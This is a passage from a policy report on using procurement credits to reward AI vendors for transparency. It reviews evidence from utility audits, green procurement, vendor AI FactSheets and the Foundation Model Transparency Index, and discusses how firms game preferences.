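A preference can still encourage a lot of disclosure that the laws don't require. The California and New York laws concentrate on catastrophic risks. A benefits office that wants to know how often a model will wrongly flag a claim would learn very little from a report on whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The European duty to inform companies that build on a model is more useful to buyers because it gives resellers some of the information they would need to earn a credit. However, it doesn't require resellers to pass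 everything on to a government customer.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. They include telling the organisation that uses a system about its accuracy and limits. Until then, a European buyer could give credit to vendors that supply this information early. Once the duties apply, the buyer would need to give that credit for something else.

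## Have scored criteria changed how suppliers behave?

Scored criteria have changed how suppliers behave in at least one well-documented case. When an Italian utility told its contractors that it would score them on audited past work, their compliance with its standards rose from about 25% to 90%. The evidence from environmental purchasing is weaker, and the best evidence on disclosure comes from requirements that earned no points. In all these cases, it is hard to tell whether suppliers changed or whether those that already complied won more often.

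### A utility that scored past performance

Acea supplies electricity and water in and around Rome. In October 2007, after fatal accidents on its work sites, it began checking the contractors who maintain its power grid against a fixed list of 136 items, from helmets and warning signs to machinery and paperwork. In *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) studied almost ten years of results from 8,974 audits of 73 contractors.

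For the first two months, Acea concealed what the audits were for. Then, on 20 December 2007, it told contractors that it planned to stop awarding contracts on price alone. At four more meetings over the next 13 months, it showed them how a better audit record would help them win and told each firm its own result. The first auction under the new rule took place only in 2010. The scoring rule was:

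*S* = 0.75 × (1 − *p*/*r*) + 0.25 × *R*

*p* is the firm's price, and *r* is the reserve price, the most Acea would pay. *R* is the share of audited items the firm had passed in the previous 12 months, weighted by importance. Raising *R* from 0.25 to 0.90 helped a firm as much as cutting its price by nearly 22% of the reserve price, far more than California's 5% credit for small firms. But this advantage held only against rivals that hadn't improved. In the auctions of early 2011, every bidder had an *R* above 0.76, so a perfect record gave a firm an advantage of at most 8% of the reserve price over any rival.

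Contractors passed these shares of the items that auditors checked:

| | Before the announcement | After it, but before scoring | During scoring | After scoring ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work site regularity | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Work site safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Documentation | 33% | 65% | 84% | 93% |
| Execution of the work | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Equipment and machinery | 70% | 93% | 96% | 95% |

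Most of the improvement came while Acea was still choosing the cheapest bid, so better firms winning more contracts on their scores can't have caused it. Andreyanov and colleagues also find the December 2007 jump when they compare each supplier with its own earlier record. Contractors had been most likely to fail the items that carried the most weight, but after the announcement they were most likely to pass them. Being audited doesn't explain the change, because compliance stayed low while contractors were being audited but didn't know that the results would affect future contracts.

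Of the 70 firms that bid before the announcement, 36 never bid again, and only three new firms joined. Andreyanov and colleagues found that the departures were gradual and that the firms that left had bid much like those that stayed. The number of bids per auction held steady at about 11 because the remaining firms bid more often. Losing half the bidders might be a bigger problem for a buyer that starts with only four or five.

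Blackouts also became fewer and shorter compared with those at other Italian utilities, by about 43 minutes a year for the average customer, which suggests that the better audit results didn't just come from contractors learning to please the auditors. (The paper prints "hours", but its estimate of the savings works only for minutes.) Acea's water business, which kept the old system, showed no comparable improvement.

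### Who paid for the improvement

Acea apparently did not pay higher prices. In the year or so after the announcement, winning bids fell by 6% to 7% of the reserve price. Firms had an extra reason to win contracts because they could build up an audit record only while they had work under way. Once most firms had good records, prices returned to roughly their earlier level.

To isolate the effect of the scoring rule, Andreyanov and colleagues simulated 34 of the scored auctions as if only price had counted. The average winning discount would have been 27.0% of the reserve price, compared with 26.8% under scoring, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Scoring sometimes selected a costlier firm, but it also made careful, expensive firms compete more closely with careless, cheaper ones, which cut the winner's expected profit by about 12%.

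Under a worst-case assumption, prices rose by €2.2 million a year, but the estimated benefit from fewer blackouts was still three times as large. Andreyanov and colleagues also estimate safety benefits of €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year, though that figure depends on a rule of thumb about how many small lapses lead to one death.

The contractors therefore bore much of the cost, and they objected. Acea's lawyers also disagreed over whether Italian and European law allowed a buyer to score a supplier's record instead of its offer. Acea dropped the rule in 2011, after about a year. A European transparency preference could face the same legal doubt if it rewarded a company's general openness instead of its documentation for the system it was selling.

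Compliance stayed near 90% after the rule ended, perhaps because firms had already bought better equipment and trained their staff. But the audits continued, and Acea's inspectors could now stop work if they found serious problems. This case therefore doesn't show that a year of extra points for disclosure would keep vendors disclosing indefinitely.

The audits made the scheme possible. Acea chose the sites at random each week, and chose each three-person team at random from about a dozen engineers, to make bribery harder. Its contracts had always included penalties for poor work, but Acea never enforced them because the Italian courts were too slow. Scoring let it penalize suppliers without going to court. Agencies that now rely on contract clauses to get information from AI vendors could face a similar problem, since terminating a contract is a drastic response to a missing test report.

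### A discount for cutting emissions

The Dutch CO2 Performance Ladder is closer to a price credit. According to the OECD's *The Netherlands’ CO2 Performance Ladder*, it began in 2009 and certifies companies at levels that reflect their commitment to reducing emissions. Public buyers then treat a certified company's bid as if its price were lower.

Amsterdam gives discounts of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 8% for levels one to five. On a €1 million bid, the top level is worth €80,000 when the city compares bids, which is €30,000 more than level four. A company without a certificate can still bid. It can also claim the discount for a level it promises to reach, which lets it put off some of the expense until it has won, but it must show after a year that it reached that level.

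An independent auditor, rather than city officials, judges a bidder's emissions plan for the certificate and checks again every year. According to the scheme's owner, CO2 Performance Ladder (2024), a company can use one certificate in tenders from every participating buyer. A small discount can therefore justify a large fixed cost if enough buyers offer it. The owner reports that 75% of certificate holders are small or medium-sized firms, and that the discount and efficiency savings more than cover the cost of certification.

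It is less clear whether the Ladder lowers emissions. Action Sustainability, citing research from Utrecht University, reports that certified organisations cut their emissions at twice the national average. But a builder that already plans to replace its diesel machinery has the most to gain from a certificate, so certified firms might have beaten the average without the discount. A better test would compare firms' emissions before and after they joined with those of similar firms that never did. For now, the Ladder is good evidence that firms will submit to yearly audits where buyers offer a discount of a few percent, but much weaker evidence that the discount changes what they do.

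### Green building rules that spread to private developers

A government may also hope that its purchases will change how suppliers treat their other customers. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) tested this in California, where some cities required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard. Most of the rules named LEED, a certification that awards points for features such as bike racks or cleaned-up land. The rules set a minimum requirement for the cities' own buildings and gave private developers no reward for meeting it.

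Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 cities that had such a rule with 180 similar cities that did not. For each year since adopting its rule, a city had about two more private buildings registered for LEED than its matches, which they describe as a 30% increase. It also gained more architects, contractors and other professionals who had passed the LEED exam. Registrations rose by about 12% in neighbouring cities that had no rule of their own, so special treatment from a city's own planning office can't fully explain the increase.

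The most likely explanation is that developers and their suppliers are each waiting for the other to act first. Developers won't commit to a standard that few architects understand, and architects won't study for an exam if nobody is asking for the qualification. A city that needs certified buildings gives architects a reason to qualify, and private developers can then hire them. The results fit this explanation better than the idea that the rules merely made people aware of LEED, because the effect was no larger in cities whose residents bought more hybrid cars or voted for environmental measures.

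The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel follow the same cities over time. The increase remained significant in neighbouring cities, but was too uncertain to distinguish from zero in the cities with rules. The number of accredited professionals in the neighbouring cities was also already growing faster before the rules took effect, possibly because people had heard they were coming.

If the result holds, it shows a real change in behaviour, because the private developers weren't competing for city contracts. AI resellers and upstream developers may be in a similar standoff over test records. But Simcoe and Toffel caution against applying their findings where government is a small customer. Government accounted for about a quarter of US spending on building maintenance and repair, a far larger share than it contributes to Anthropic's revenue.

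LEED also shows the risk of rewarding features instead of results. It emphasizes a building's design more than the energy it uses, and the evidence that it lowers running costs is mixed. A preference that rewarded vendors for having a model card, whatever the card contained, would have the same defect.

### Swedish cleaning contracts

Sweden's experience is the least encouraging. *Using public procurement to implement environmental policy* (Lundberg, Marklund and colleagues, 2015) examined 337 public purchases of cleaning services from 2009 and 2010. Buyers used 28 different environmental criteria, averaging four or five per purchase. Some were minimum requirements, while meeting others earned bidders credit in the scoring.

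Lundberg and colleagues reasoned that a criterion that is expensive to meet should discourage some firms from bidding. If it does not affect who bids, firms probably comply already or can do so at almost no cost, and the criterion changes little. They found only weak effects on bidding. Asking for eco-labelled cleaning products even made firms more likely to bid, presumably because it attracted those that already used them, which would mean the buyer was rewarding existing practice.

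This method can't distinguish a firm that bought cleaner equipment in order to bid from one that had owned it for years. The study also doesn't separate the effect of scored criteria from that of minimum requirements. So it is evidence that the criteria put little pressure on firms, but it doesn't measure whether firms changed how they clean.

The only criterion that reduced the number of bidders was a request for an environmental management system, meaning documented procedures for managing a firm's environmental impact. The bids that buyers did receive were also more likely to fail the initial screening. Firms could submit their own description instead of a formal certificate, and Lundberg and colleagues suggest that some descriptions were incomplete or hard for officials to interpret. Requirements on chemicals also led to more rejected bids but did not reduce the number of bidders, which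 suggests that firms had misunderstood what they needed to show. If agencies let each AI vendor choose the format of its disclosures, some disclosures could also be incomplete or hard to interpret.

Buyers announced in only 10% of the purchases that they would monitor environmental performance. Bids in those purchases were more likely to pass the screening, perhaps because firms took the criteria more seriously.

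Using later data from the same industry, Drake, Lundberg and Lundberg (2024) concluded in *Market response to environmental policy via public procurement* that environmental criteria might not influence bids enough to be an effective policy. Bids rose over time and competition fell, which they attribute partly to new rules that made bidding more complicated.

### Government contractors that became more open

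There is also evidence on transparency itself, although it concerns financial reporting. Samuels (2020), in *Government Procurement and Changes in Firm Transparency*, found that US companies gave investors better information once they began working for the federal government.

The government didn't ask for this openness. Before awarding certain contracts, officials check whether a firm's accounting system can track costs accurately, and they may audit its records for years afterwards. Samuels argues that firms improve their internal records to satisfy the auditors, which makes it easier to inform everyone else. The study measures openness in several ways, including how often managers published forecasts and how soon after year-end the firm announced its earnings.

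Companies that already kept good records might have been more likely to win contracts, so Samuels compared firms before and after their first contract, and with similar firms that had none. The improvement was greater where the contract brought more scrutiny of the firm's accounts. Samuels also studied a change that contractors hadn't chosen. In 1970 Congress created a board to set cost accounting standards for defence contractors, who also had to describe their accounting methods to the government. Trading in the largest contractors' shares then became more active than trading in the shares of other firms in the same industries, a sign that investors had better information.

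*Bridging the Gap*, another study of government suppliers, also found that they had better financial reporting, but attributed only part of the difference to improvements after they started contracting. Some were probably more transparent to begin with.

These findings suggest that giving information to one agency in confidence can eventually lead a firm to disclose more publicly. An AI vendor that had to keep careful test records for a government customer might publish more of them because the work was already done. However, the effect in Samuels's data was stronger for goods and services that aren't sold commercially. Commercial products are generally exempt from the strictest accounting requirements, and most AI software that agencies buy is commercial.

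Disclosure requirements don't necessarily deter bidders. Federal law makes suppliers on contracts above a certain size give officials the data behind their prices, unless enough firms are competing. In *Accounting Disclosure Requirements in Procurement Contracting*, Nathan found more competition and fewer cost overruns on contracts above the threshold than on those below. Part of the extra competition may come from the exemption, which gives everyone involved a reason to find another bidder.

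Firms care who sees their information. *Proprietary Information Cost of Contracting with the Government* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that companies became more willing to bid after a Supreme Court decision made it easier to keep contractors' information out of public records releases.

### A disclosure question that earned no points

The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Public Disclosure of Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Reduction Goals* (2016) required bidders that had received at least $7.5 million in federal contracts the year before to state whether they published their emissions and whether they published a goal for reducing them. Publishing either was voluntary, and smaller contractors could choose whether to answer.

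A company could truthfully answer "no" and still compete, and the provision gave no points for "yes", so publishing did not improve a bidder's chance of winning. Some companies may have started publishing their emissions to avoid the embarrassment of answering "no", but a company that answered "yes" could equally have been publishing them for years.

Agencies stopped using the question in 2025, after President Trump revoked an earlier order on sustainability. The Defense Department barred it from new solicitations in March, according to McDonald Hopkins' *DoD Issues Class Deviation Revoking Sustainability Clauses*, and GSA (2025) told its officials to leave it out and ignore any answers. HHS's *FAR Class Deviation 2025-02* (2025) warned bidders that the question might still appear in the government's registration system. In January 2025, the government withdrew a stricter 2022 proposal that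 would have made major suppliers publish their emissions, according to PolicyRisk's *Federal Acquisition Regulation*.

A vendor deciding whether to spend money on AI documentation could reasonably worry that a transparency preference would disappear just as quickly.

### What the successful cases have in common

The best evidence of changed behaviour comes from cases where somebody other than the supplier checked the result. Acea sent engineers to work sites, the organisation behind LEED reviewed applications, and federal auditors examined contractors' books. Most Swedish buyers didn't announce any monitoring. A vendor's own statement about its AI system would be closer to the Swedish case unless the agency could test that statement.

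Acea's contractors also knew what would count, because they had a fixed list of scored items, and they worked hardest on the items with the most weight. An agency that offered credit for "transparency" in general would tell vendors much less about what to disclose than one that offered credit for, say, reporting error rates on a specified set of benefit claims.

The suppliers' effort was useful beyond a single contract. A firm's Acea audit scores carried over from one auction to the next, an architect with a LEED qualification could also work for private developers, and a better accounting system helped the whole company. AI vendors would have a similar reason to invest in documentation if many agencies accepted the same documents.

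Acea was also the largest buyer in its market, so its contractors' behavior is better evidence about specialist firms that depend on government contracts than about frontier developers.

Finally, Acea gave its contractors more than two years' notice before scores affected an award. An AI vendor that first learns of a preference when the solicitation appears may have only a few weeks to respond. It can submit existing documents in that time, but it can't produce a year of test results, so the credit would go mostly to vendors that already had them.

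## What do AI vendors reveal when asked, and what do they hold back?

AI vendors will usually tell a government what their product is for. They are much less willing to describe their training data or report how well the product did in tests. Some withhold this information to protect their business, and others never had it. A modest reward could plausibly persuade vendors to disclose test results and known limits. It probably couldn't persuade a frontier developer to disclose its training data, and a reseller can't share facts that only its supplier knows.

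In the simplest economic theory of disclosure, vendors need no reward for disclosing, because buyers treat silence as a bad sign. A scoring preference for transparency is useful only where that theory fails.

### Why silence should look bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) argued that a seller can't fool sensible buyers by saying nothing. Grossman's example is a box that can hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can infer that a seller who promises "at least six" has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, a seller who promises nothing must have an empty box. Paul Milgrom reached a similar conclusion the same year.

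The same reasoning applies to three fraud-screening tools worth $400,000, $420,000 and $500,000 to an agency. Each vendor knows how much its tool is worth. The agency knows only that the three values are equally likely, and it pays what it expects a tool to be worth.

1. If every vendor stays silent, the agency pays the average, $440,000. The vendor with the best tool can get $500,000 by publishing its test results, so it publishes.
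2. The agency now knows that a silent vendor has one of the other two tools, and it pays their average, $410,000. The vendor with the middle tool can get $420,000 by publishing, so it publishes too.
3. Only the vendor with the worst tool is still silent. The agency pays it $400,000, exactly what it would have paid if that vendor had published.

Grossman assumed that sellers don't lie, that disclosure costs almost nothing, that buyers know the seller has the information, and that buyers reason correctly. A claim also has to be specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world.

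### Three ways the argument fails

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that disclosure costs can lead firms to withhold information. Suppose publishing costs each vendor $25,000 per contract, in staff time or lost advantage over rivals. The best vendor still gains by publishing. The middle vendor would keep only $395,000 if it published, so it prefers to stay silent and collect $410,000. It would stay silent even if the agency assumed the worst and paid $400,000.

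In 1985 Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, examined sellers that may have nothing to disclose. Suppose publishing is free but half the vendors never tested their tools. When a vendor is silent, the agency can't tell whether it has no results or disappointing ones. If only the vendors with the best results publish, a silent vendor's tool is worth $428,000 on average. That average includes three untested tools, worth $440,000 on average, for every one with known poor results and one with known middling results. A vendor with middling results therefore does better by not publishing them.

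Buyers may also read too little into a vendor's silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence, and the informed players were right, on average, about how they would react.

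Receivers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback, and an official who buys an AI system every few years gets very little. If that official treats every silent vendor as average, the agency pays a silent vendor $440,000, and the middle vendor would lose $20,000 by publishing.

Suppose the agency now offers a credit worth $20,000, which is 5% of a $400,000 rival bid, to any vendor that publishes its results, good or bad. The middle vendor faces these choices once the best vendor has published:

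| | Stay silent | Publish without the credit | Publish with the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman's assumptions hold | $410,000 | $420,000 | $440,000 |
| Publishing costs $25,000 | $410,000 | $395,000 | $415,000 |
| Half the vendors have no results | $428,000 | $420,000 | $440,000 |
| Officials treat silence as average | $440,000 | $420,000 | $440,000 |

The credit changes the middle vendor's decision when publishing is costly or when some vendors have no results, but it isn't quite enough when officials are too trusting. Teaching those officials to treat an unanswered question as a bad sign would work better and cost less. In every row, the best vendor collects the credit for results it would have published anyway. In the last three rows, the vendor with the worst tool still publishes nothing, so even a well-sized credit wouldn't get it to publish the results an agency most needs to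 see.

### What 39 completed FactSheets contained

The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 US public bodies, mostly state and local governments, asks AI vendors to complete a form called the AI FactSheet. The form has 23 open-ended questions about the vendor's system, and the coalition keeps a public registry of completed forms. In practice, vendors have to submit one to join. But the coalition mainly checks that the form is complete, so a vendor that writes "proprietary" under training data can do as well as one that describes its data. The forms are therefore a good guide to what vendors reveal when a government asks but doesn't reward a better answer.

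In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 FactSheets submitted by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people, about half from vendors and half from public agencies. Two researchers scored the forms on several topics using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. Scores ranged from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure).

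Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 got the top score. They explained clearly, for example, that a tool was for handling permits or detecting urban blight.

Twenty-two vendors got the lowest score on training data. One wrote only that it had collected a dataset with "proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. Ten vendors got the middle score. They named the type of data, such as old project files from city permitting departments, but rarely the places it came from. A small rural town couldn't tell from such an answer whether the tool was trained on data from similar towns or only from large cities.

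Twenty-one vendors reported no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned a measure of performance without giving a number. An agency reading those 18 forms faces Dye's problem, because it can't tell whether the vendor ran the test and disliked the result or never ran it. Other vendors gave a number without enough detail to interpret it, such as 90% accuracy in "internal testing". No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so an agency couldn't fairly compare the vendors' accuracy.

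Some vendors answered the question about performance by describing business benefits. One claimed that its product cut the time needed to write a report by 70% to 90%. A buyer would also want to know how many mistakes those reports contained.

All 39 vendors had chosen to deal with a coalition that promotes disclosure, so other vendors may well reveal less. The scores measure how informative the answers were, but the researchers didn't check whether the answers were true.

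### Why vendors held back

Many vendors saw the FactSheet as advertising. Potential customers might first come across a product in the registry, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some buyers encouraged this view. One official told Kuehnert and colleagues that what mattered was how a product solved a problem, not how it worked. A vendor that expects such buyers has little reason to pay for a test that might make its product look worse.

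Vendors also feared that competitors would use public records requests to obtain whatever they wrote. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act. The fear was greatest among small firms without much legal support. This fits the earlier evidence that companies bid more readily when they can more easily keep their information private.

These vendors most wanted to protect their methods, such as how they wrote prompts or fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further for a particular task). One called its methods "our edge". But a vendor can report how often its tool wrongly flags a claim without revealing how it built the tool, so fear of competitors explains the missing methods better than the missing test results. Some of those results may be missing because they were poor or because nobody ran the tests, but the forms don't show whether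 either is true.

Kuehnert and colleagues found that some vendors became more candid as they came to trust an agency. One official described a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it didn't expect a "gotcha". The researchers conclude that FactSheets work better as the start of a conversation than as the basis for an evaluation. They advise the coalition not to certify a product's quality based on a FactSheet alone.

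If a scoring preference makes the form affect who wins, a vendor could lose the contract by giving an honest but imperfect answer, and officials have less freedom to help one bidder improve its answer. Giving credit for any properly documented result would partly offset the risk to vendors, but the same officials would still see a bad result when they judged the product's quality.

### What a reseller can and can't disclose

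Vendors that had built their products on another developer's model told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't answer questions about the model's original training data, licences or inner workings because the developer had never given them that information. OMB's memo M-26-04 also allows for this problem. Some vendors wanted the form to offer standard answers for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT".

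When a reseller leaves the question about original training data blank, an agency learns almost nothing about the product's quality. But resellers can also use the fact that they didn't build the model as an excuse to skip questions they could answer. A reseller knows or could find out which model it uses, what data and instructions it added, and how the finished product performs. Some vendors stressed on their forms that performance depended on the customer's data or prompts. That is partly true, but they could still have tested the product on typical examples.

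The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose, awards the point for a missing item if the company states that it lacks the information and names the party that has it. An agency that borrowed this rule could give a reseller credit for naming its upstream developer and listing the questions only that developer can answer, but no credit for a blank answer.

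Grossman suggested that a seller who can't easily describe a product's quality can instead offer a guarantee against something the buyer will be able to observe, such as a car breaking down. A reseller that knows nothing about the original training data could still promise a partial refund if its chatbot gave wrong answers to more than 2% of a city's test questions. This promise would cost a reseller more if its product were poor, so the city could learn something about quality from the offer.

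### What upstream developers leave blank

Developers don't publish many of the facts that resellers can't provide. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading models. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The companies have since replaced many of these models, so the scores are better evidence of their disclosure habits than of what they publish about today's products.

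The table gives the average share of points that companies earned on selected topics:

| Topic | Average score | What companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% | Eight of the 13 earned no points |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% | None gave detailed figures on the amount of use |
| Computing power and energy | 26% | Only IBM and Writer gave the computing power used in the final training run |
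| How the company acquired its data | 31% | Only IBM named its licensed sources |
| Risks | 32% | Four published the results of risk tests when they released the model |
| Capabilities | 40% | Twelve published test results, but only two gave enough for outsiders to repeat the tests |
| Release and updates | 69% | All published terms of use and a log of changes |
| Acceptable use | 69% | All listed permitted and prohibited uses |

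No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results for. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without being good at the task, so buyers can't take even the published results at face value.

Companies gave several reasons for leaving questions blank. Anthropic used the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 questions. Google warned that details of its training data could help attackers plant harmful material in it. It also argued that figures on computing power, combined with other disclosures, could help competitors work out its methods. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

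Companies have more choice about what to disclose than their answers suggest, though these dangers are real. IBM earned every point for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, while Midjourney and the French developer Mistral earned none. IBM probably had less to lose than a frontier developer, since it put the cost of building one of its small models at only $10 million.

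The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Much of the fall could come from changes in the Index. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, the researchers made several others stricter, and they added companies that disclose little. But some companies also withdrew information they had once given. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but not on Llama 4.

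Developers may be telling selected partners more and the public less. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that model providers were increasingly sharing information privately, while progress on public disclosure was uneven.

### Does asking work?

The Index offers developers no money, but it asks them directly for information and publishes their scores. In 2024, when its researchers first asked companies to write their own reports, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers had to write from public sources.

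Companies that agree to write a report may be more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues checked this with six questions they could answer from public material whether or not a company cooperated. Companies that wrote their own reports earned 4.6 of the six points on average, compared with 3.5 for the others. This gap is much smaller than the gap in overall scores, so asking companies probably drew out information they would not otherwise have published.

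The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build the model into their own products. If so, governments might get more disclosure by demanding it as customers. But the pattern is based on very few companies, and Amazon, which the researchers also class as business-focused, scored only 39.

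The largest developers finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. A procurement preference for transparency would give them a reason, though a small one for a frontier developer.

### What a modest reward could change

A credit for describing a product's intended use or publishing its terms of use would mostly reward vendors for what they already do. Test results are a better target because more than half of the FactSheets had none, and a specialist vendor can produce them without revealing its methods, paying only for staff time and testing. The credit would need to cover results from a stated test on stated data, since most vendors that reported no results still mentioned a performance measure. Vendors with middling results would be the most likely to respond to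 the credit. To see the worst results, an agency would have to run the test itself or require all bidders to report theirs.

Vendors also lose little by disclosing known limits, the names of upstream models and general descriptions of security measures. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the Index described how they protect their models from theft, and some did so for the first time because the researchers had asked. A specialist vendor might also name the cities that supplied its training data if the credit outweighed the embarrassment of revealing how few there were.

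A 5% credit is unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to describe its training data in detail, because doing so risks another lawsuit like the one Anthropic settled. Legal duties are more likely to work, and Wan and colleagues expect the EU's required public summaries of training data to raise scores in later editions of the Index.

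## How do firms game a preference?

Some firms game a preference by claiming a status they don't have. Others stay within the rules but rearrange their business to qualify, or put all their effort into whatever earns points. Sometimes the buyer's officials help them. Most of these tactics would let an AI vendor earn a credit while telling the buyer very little, although the examples so far assumed that a vendor with a credit had disclosed something useful.

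### Front companies

In a pass-through scheme, a small firm acts as a front by winning a contract reserved for small businesses and handing nearly all the work and money to a larger firm that couldn't have qualified.

The Justice Department's *Government Contractor and Executives to Pay $21.3M to Resolve Fraud Scheme* describes a scheme that ran from about April 2017 to May 2025. Two companies, Broadway Electric and Cornerstone Contracting, used small firms to get federal contracts set aside for such firms, including those owned by disabled veterans. The two companies wrote and priced the bids in the small firms' names, chose the subcontractors and largely ran the work. Their staff also wrote to agencies from the small firms' email domains. The small firms typically received 1% to 3% of the contract's value. Broadway, Cornerstone and two executives admitted to this conduct in the June 2026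 settlement.

At those rates, renting a status is cheap. A large firm that rented one for 3% of a $400,000 contract would pay $12,000 for a 5% credit worth $20,000. It would come out $8,000 ahead, minus its expected loss from getting caught. A set-aside is worth more than a credit to an ineligible firm, because the firm can't bid at all without the front.

In *Defense Procurement*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 32 court cases involving defence contractors with hidden or confusing ownership. In 20 of them, according to SmallGovCon's *Complicated Business Structures Contribute to Set-Aside Fraud, GAO Finds*, contractors or their employees were convicted, pleaded guilty or settled over false claims that they were eligible for set-asides. GAO chose cases in which ownership was the problem, so the figure doesn't show how many set-aside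 contracts go to front companies.

I don't know of a reliable estimate of that share, and official announcements don't give one. In March 2026 the Small Business Administration began removing 628 of the 4,300 firms in its programme for disadvantaged businesses (SBA, 2026). It was removing them because they hadn't handed over financial records, which doesn't prove they were fronts. GSA publicised a fraud figure of $13 billion, but the settlements it cited total only $117 million (Wakeman, 2026, *GSA's $13 billion fraud claim relies on cases predating task force*).

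An AI vendor could set up something like a front without lying. A reseller could earn the transparency credit by thoroughly documenting its own chat window and the instructions it gives the model, while the buyer would learn nothing about the model itself, which comes from an upstream developer and does nearly all the work.

### Counting components

Domestic preferences depend on how officials count a product's parts. Under the Buy American Act, domestic components must make up more than 65% of the cost of all components in most manufactured goods delivered to federal agencies between 2024 and 2028. The Defense Department's version, in *Subpart 225.1*, also counts components from certain "qualifying" countries, so a product that fails the test at a civilian agency can pass it at the Pentagon.

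Defence officials apply the test to the finished product and not to each component, which gives firms a legal way to raise their score. Suppose a device contains a $40 American casing and $60 of foreign electronic parts, which makes it 40% domestic. The maker then pays an American workshop $10 to assemble $50 of the foreign parts into a circuit board. If the board counts as an American component, that $10 of work raises the domestic share to $100 out of $110, or 91%.

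Other firms misstate where their goods come from. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$2 Million Penalty for Buy American Violations* describes a company that agreed to pay nearly $2.1 million over allegations that textile products it sold to the Defense Department broke domestic-origin rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$400,000 Penalty for Selling Chinese-Made Goods to Federal Government* describes another company, which settled claims that it had passed off Chinese goods as American after a former employee reported it.

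An AI product also has components, and a vendor could choose what to count as one. Suppose a solicitation gives credit when a vendor documents at least 75% of a system's components. A vendor could list the interface, search tool, content filter and activity log separately, document all four, and reach 80% with the model, the fifth component, undocumented.

### Staying under a limit

A firm near the size limit for a bid preference may avoid growing past it. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that in France, where many labour regulations start to apply at 50 employees, far more firms had 49 employees than 50. Those regulations don't concern purchasing, but they give firms a similar reason to stay small.

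California's small-business limit of $19 million in annual receipts applies to a three-year average, which gives firms some room to stay under it. A contractor with receipts of $15 million, $17 million and $24 million averages $18.7 million and qualifies. The following year the $15 million drops out of the average, so the contractor can take in at most $16 million if it wants to keep the preference. It might turn down a large job or send some invoices late.

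The equivalent for AI documentation is a pass mark. If a vendor earns full credit for answering eight of ten questions, it has no reason to answer a ninth and will skip the two that are most expensive or embarrassing to answer. For many vendors, those would be the questions about training data and test results, which may be the ones the buyer most needs answered.

### Why counting documents can backfire

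Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why rewarding one part of a job can make the rest worse. In their best-known example, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores will spend more time on what the tests measure and less on curiosity or clear writing.

To apply the idea to a checklist, suppose a vendor spends *t* hours producing documents and *s* hours making them informative, for instance by running better tests. Each hour of the first kind earns the vendor *α* dollars and each hour of the second kind earns *β*. The cost, *C*, depends only on the total number of hours, so the vendor's profit is:

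*αt* + *βs* − *C*(*t* + *s*)

Moving an hour from *s* to *t* leaves the cost unchanged and adds *α* − *β* to the profit. If *α* is larger than *β*, the vendor maximizes profit by moving every hour to *t*. A checklist that counts documents regardless of their content raises *α* without changing *β*.

Say a vendor has 100 hours for documentation. A thin document takes 10 hours and a useful one takes 50. Without a preference, the vendor writes two useful test reports because its hospital customers want them. An agency then offers one point for each of ten documents. The two useful reports would earn two points and ten thin documents would earn ten, so the vendor might well write the thin ones, which would give the agency more documents but less information.

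Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when a buyer can't measure an important part of the work, it may do best to offer only a weak reward for the part it can measure, or none. A fixed payment doesn't pull effort away from the unmeasured part.

The argument that thin documents written for the score displace useful reports is weaker if the two don't compete for the same hours. A vendor that can easily hire another writer could produce both. The problem also shrinks when the scored items are close to what the buyer wants. At Acea, the Italian utility, blackouts fell even though they weren't among the scored items. But an inspector can see whether a worker is wearing a helmet, and it is much harder to write a checklist item that a vendor can meet only by being informative.

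### Accurate documents that mislead

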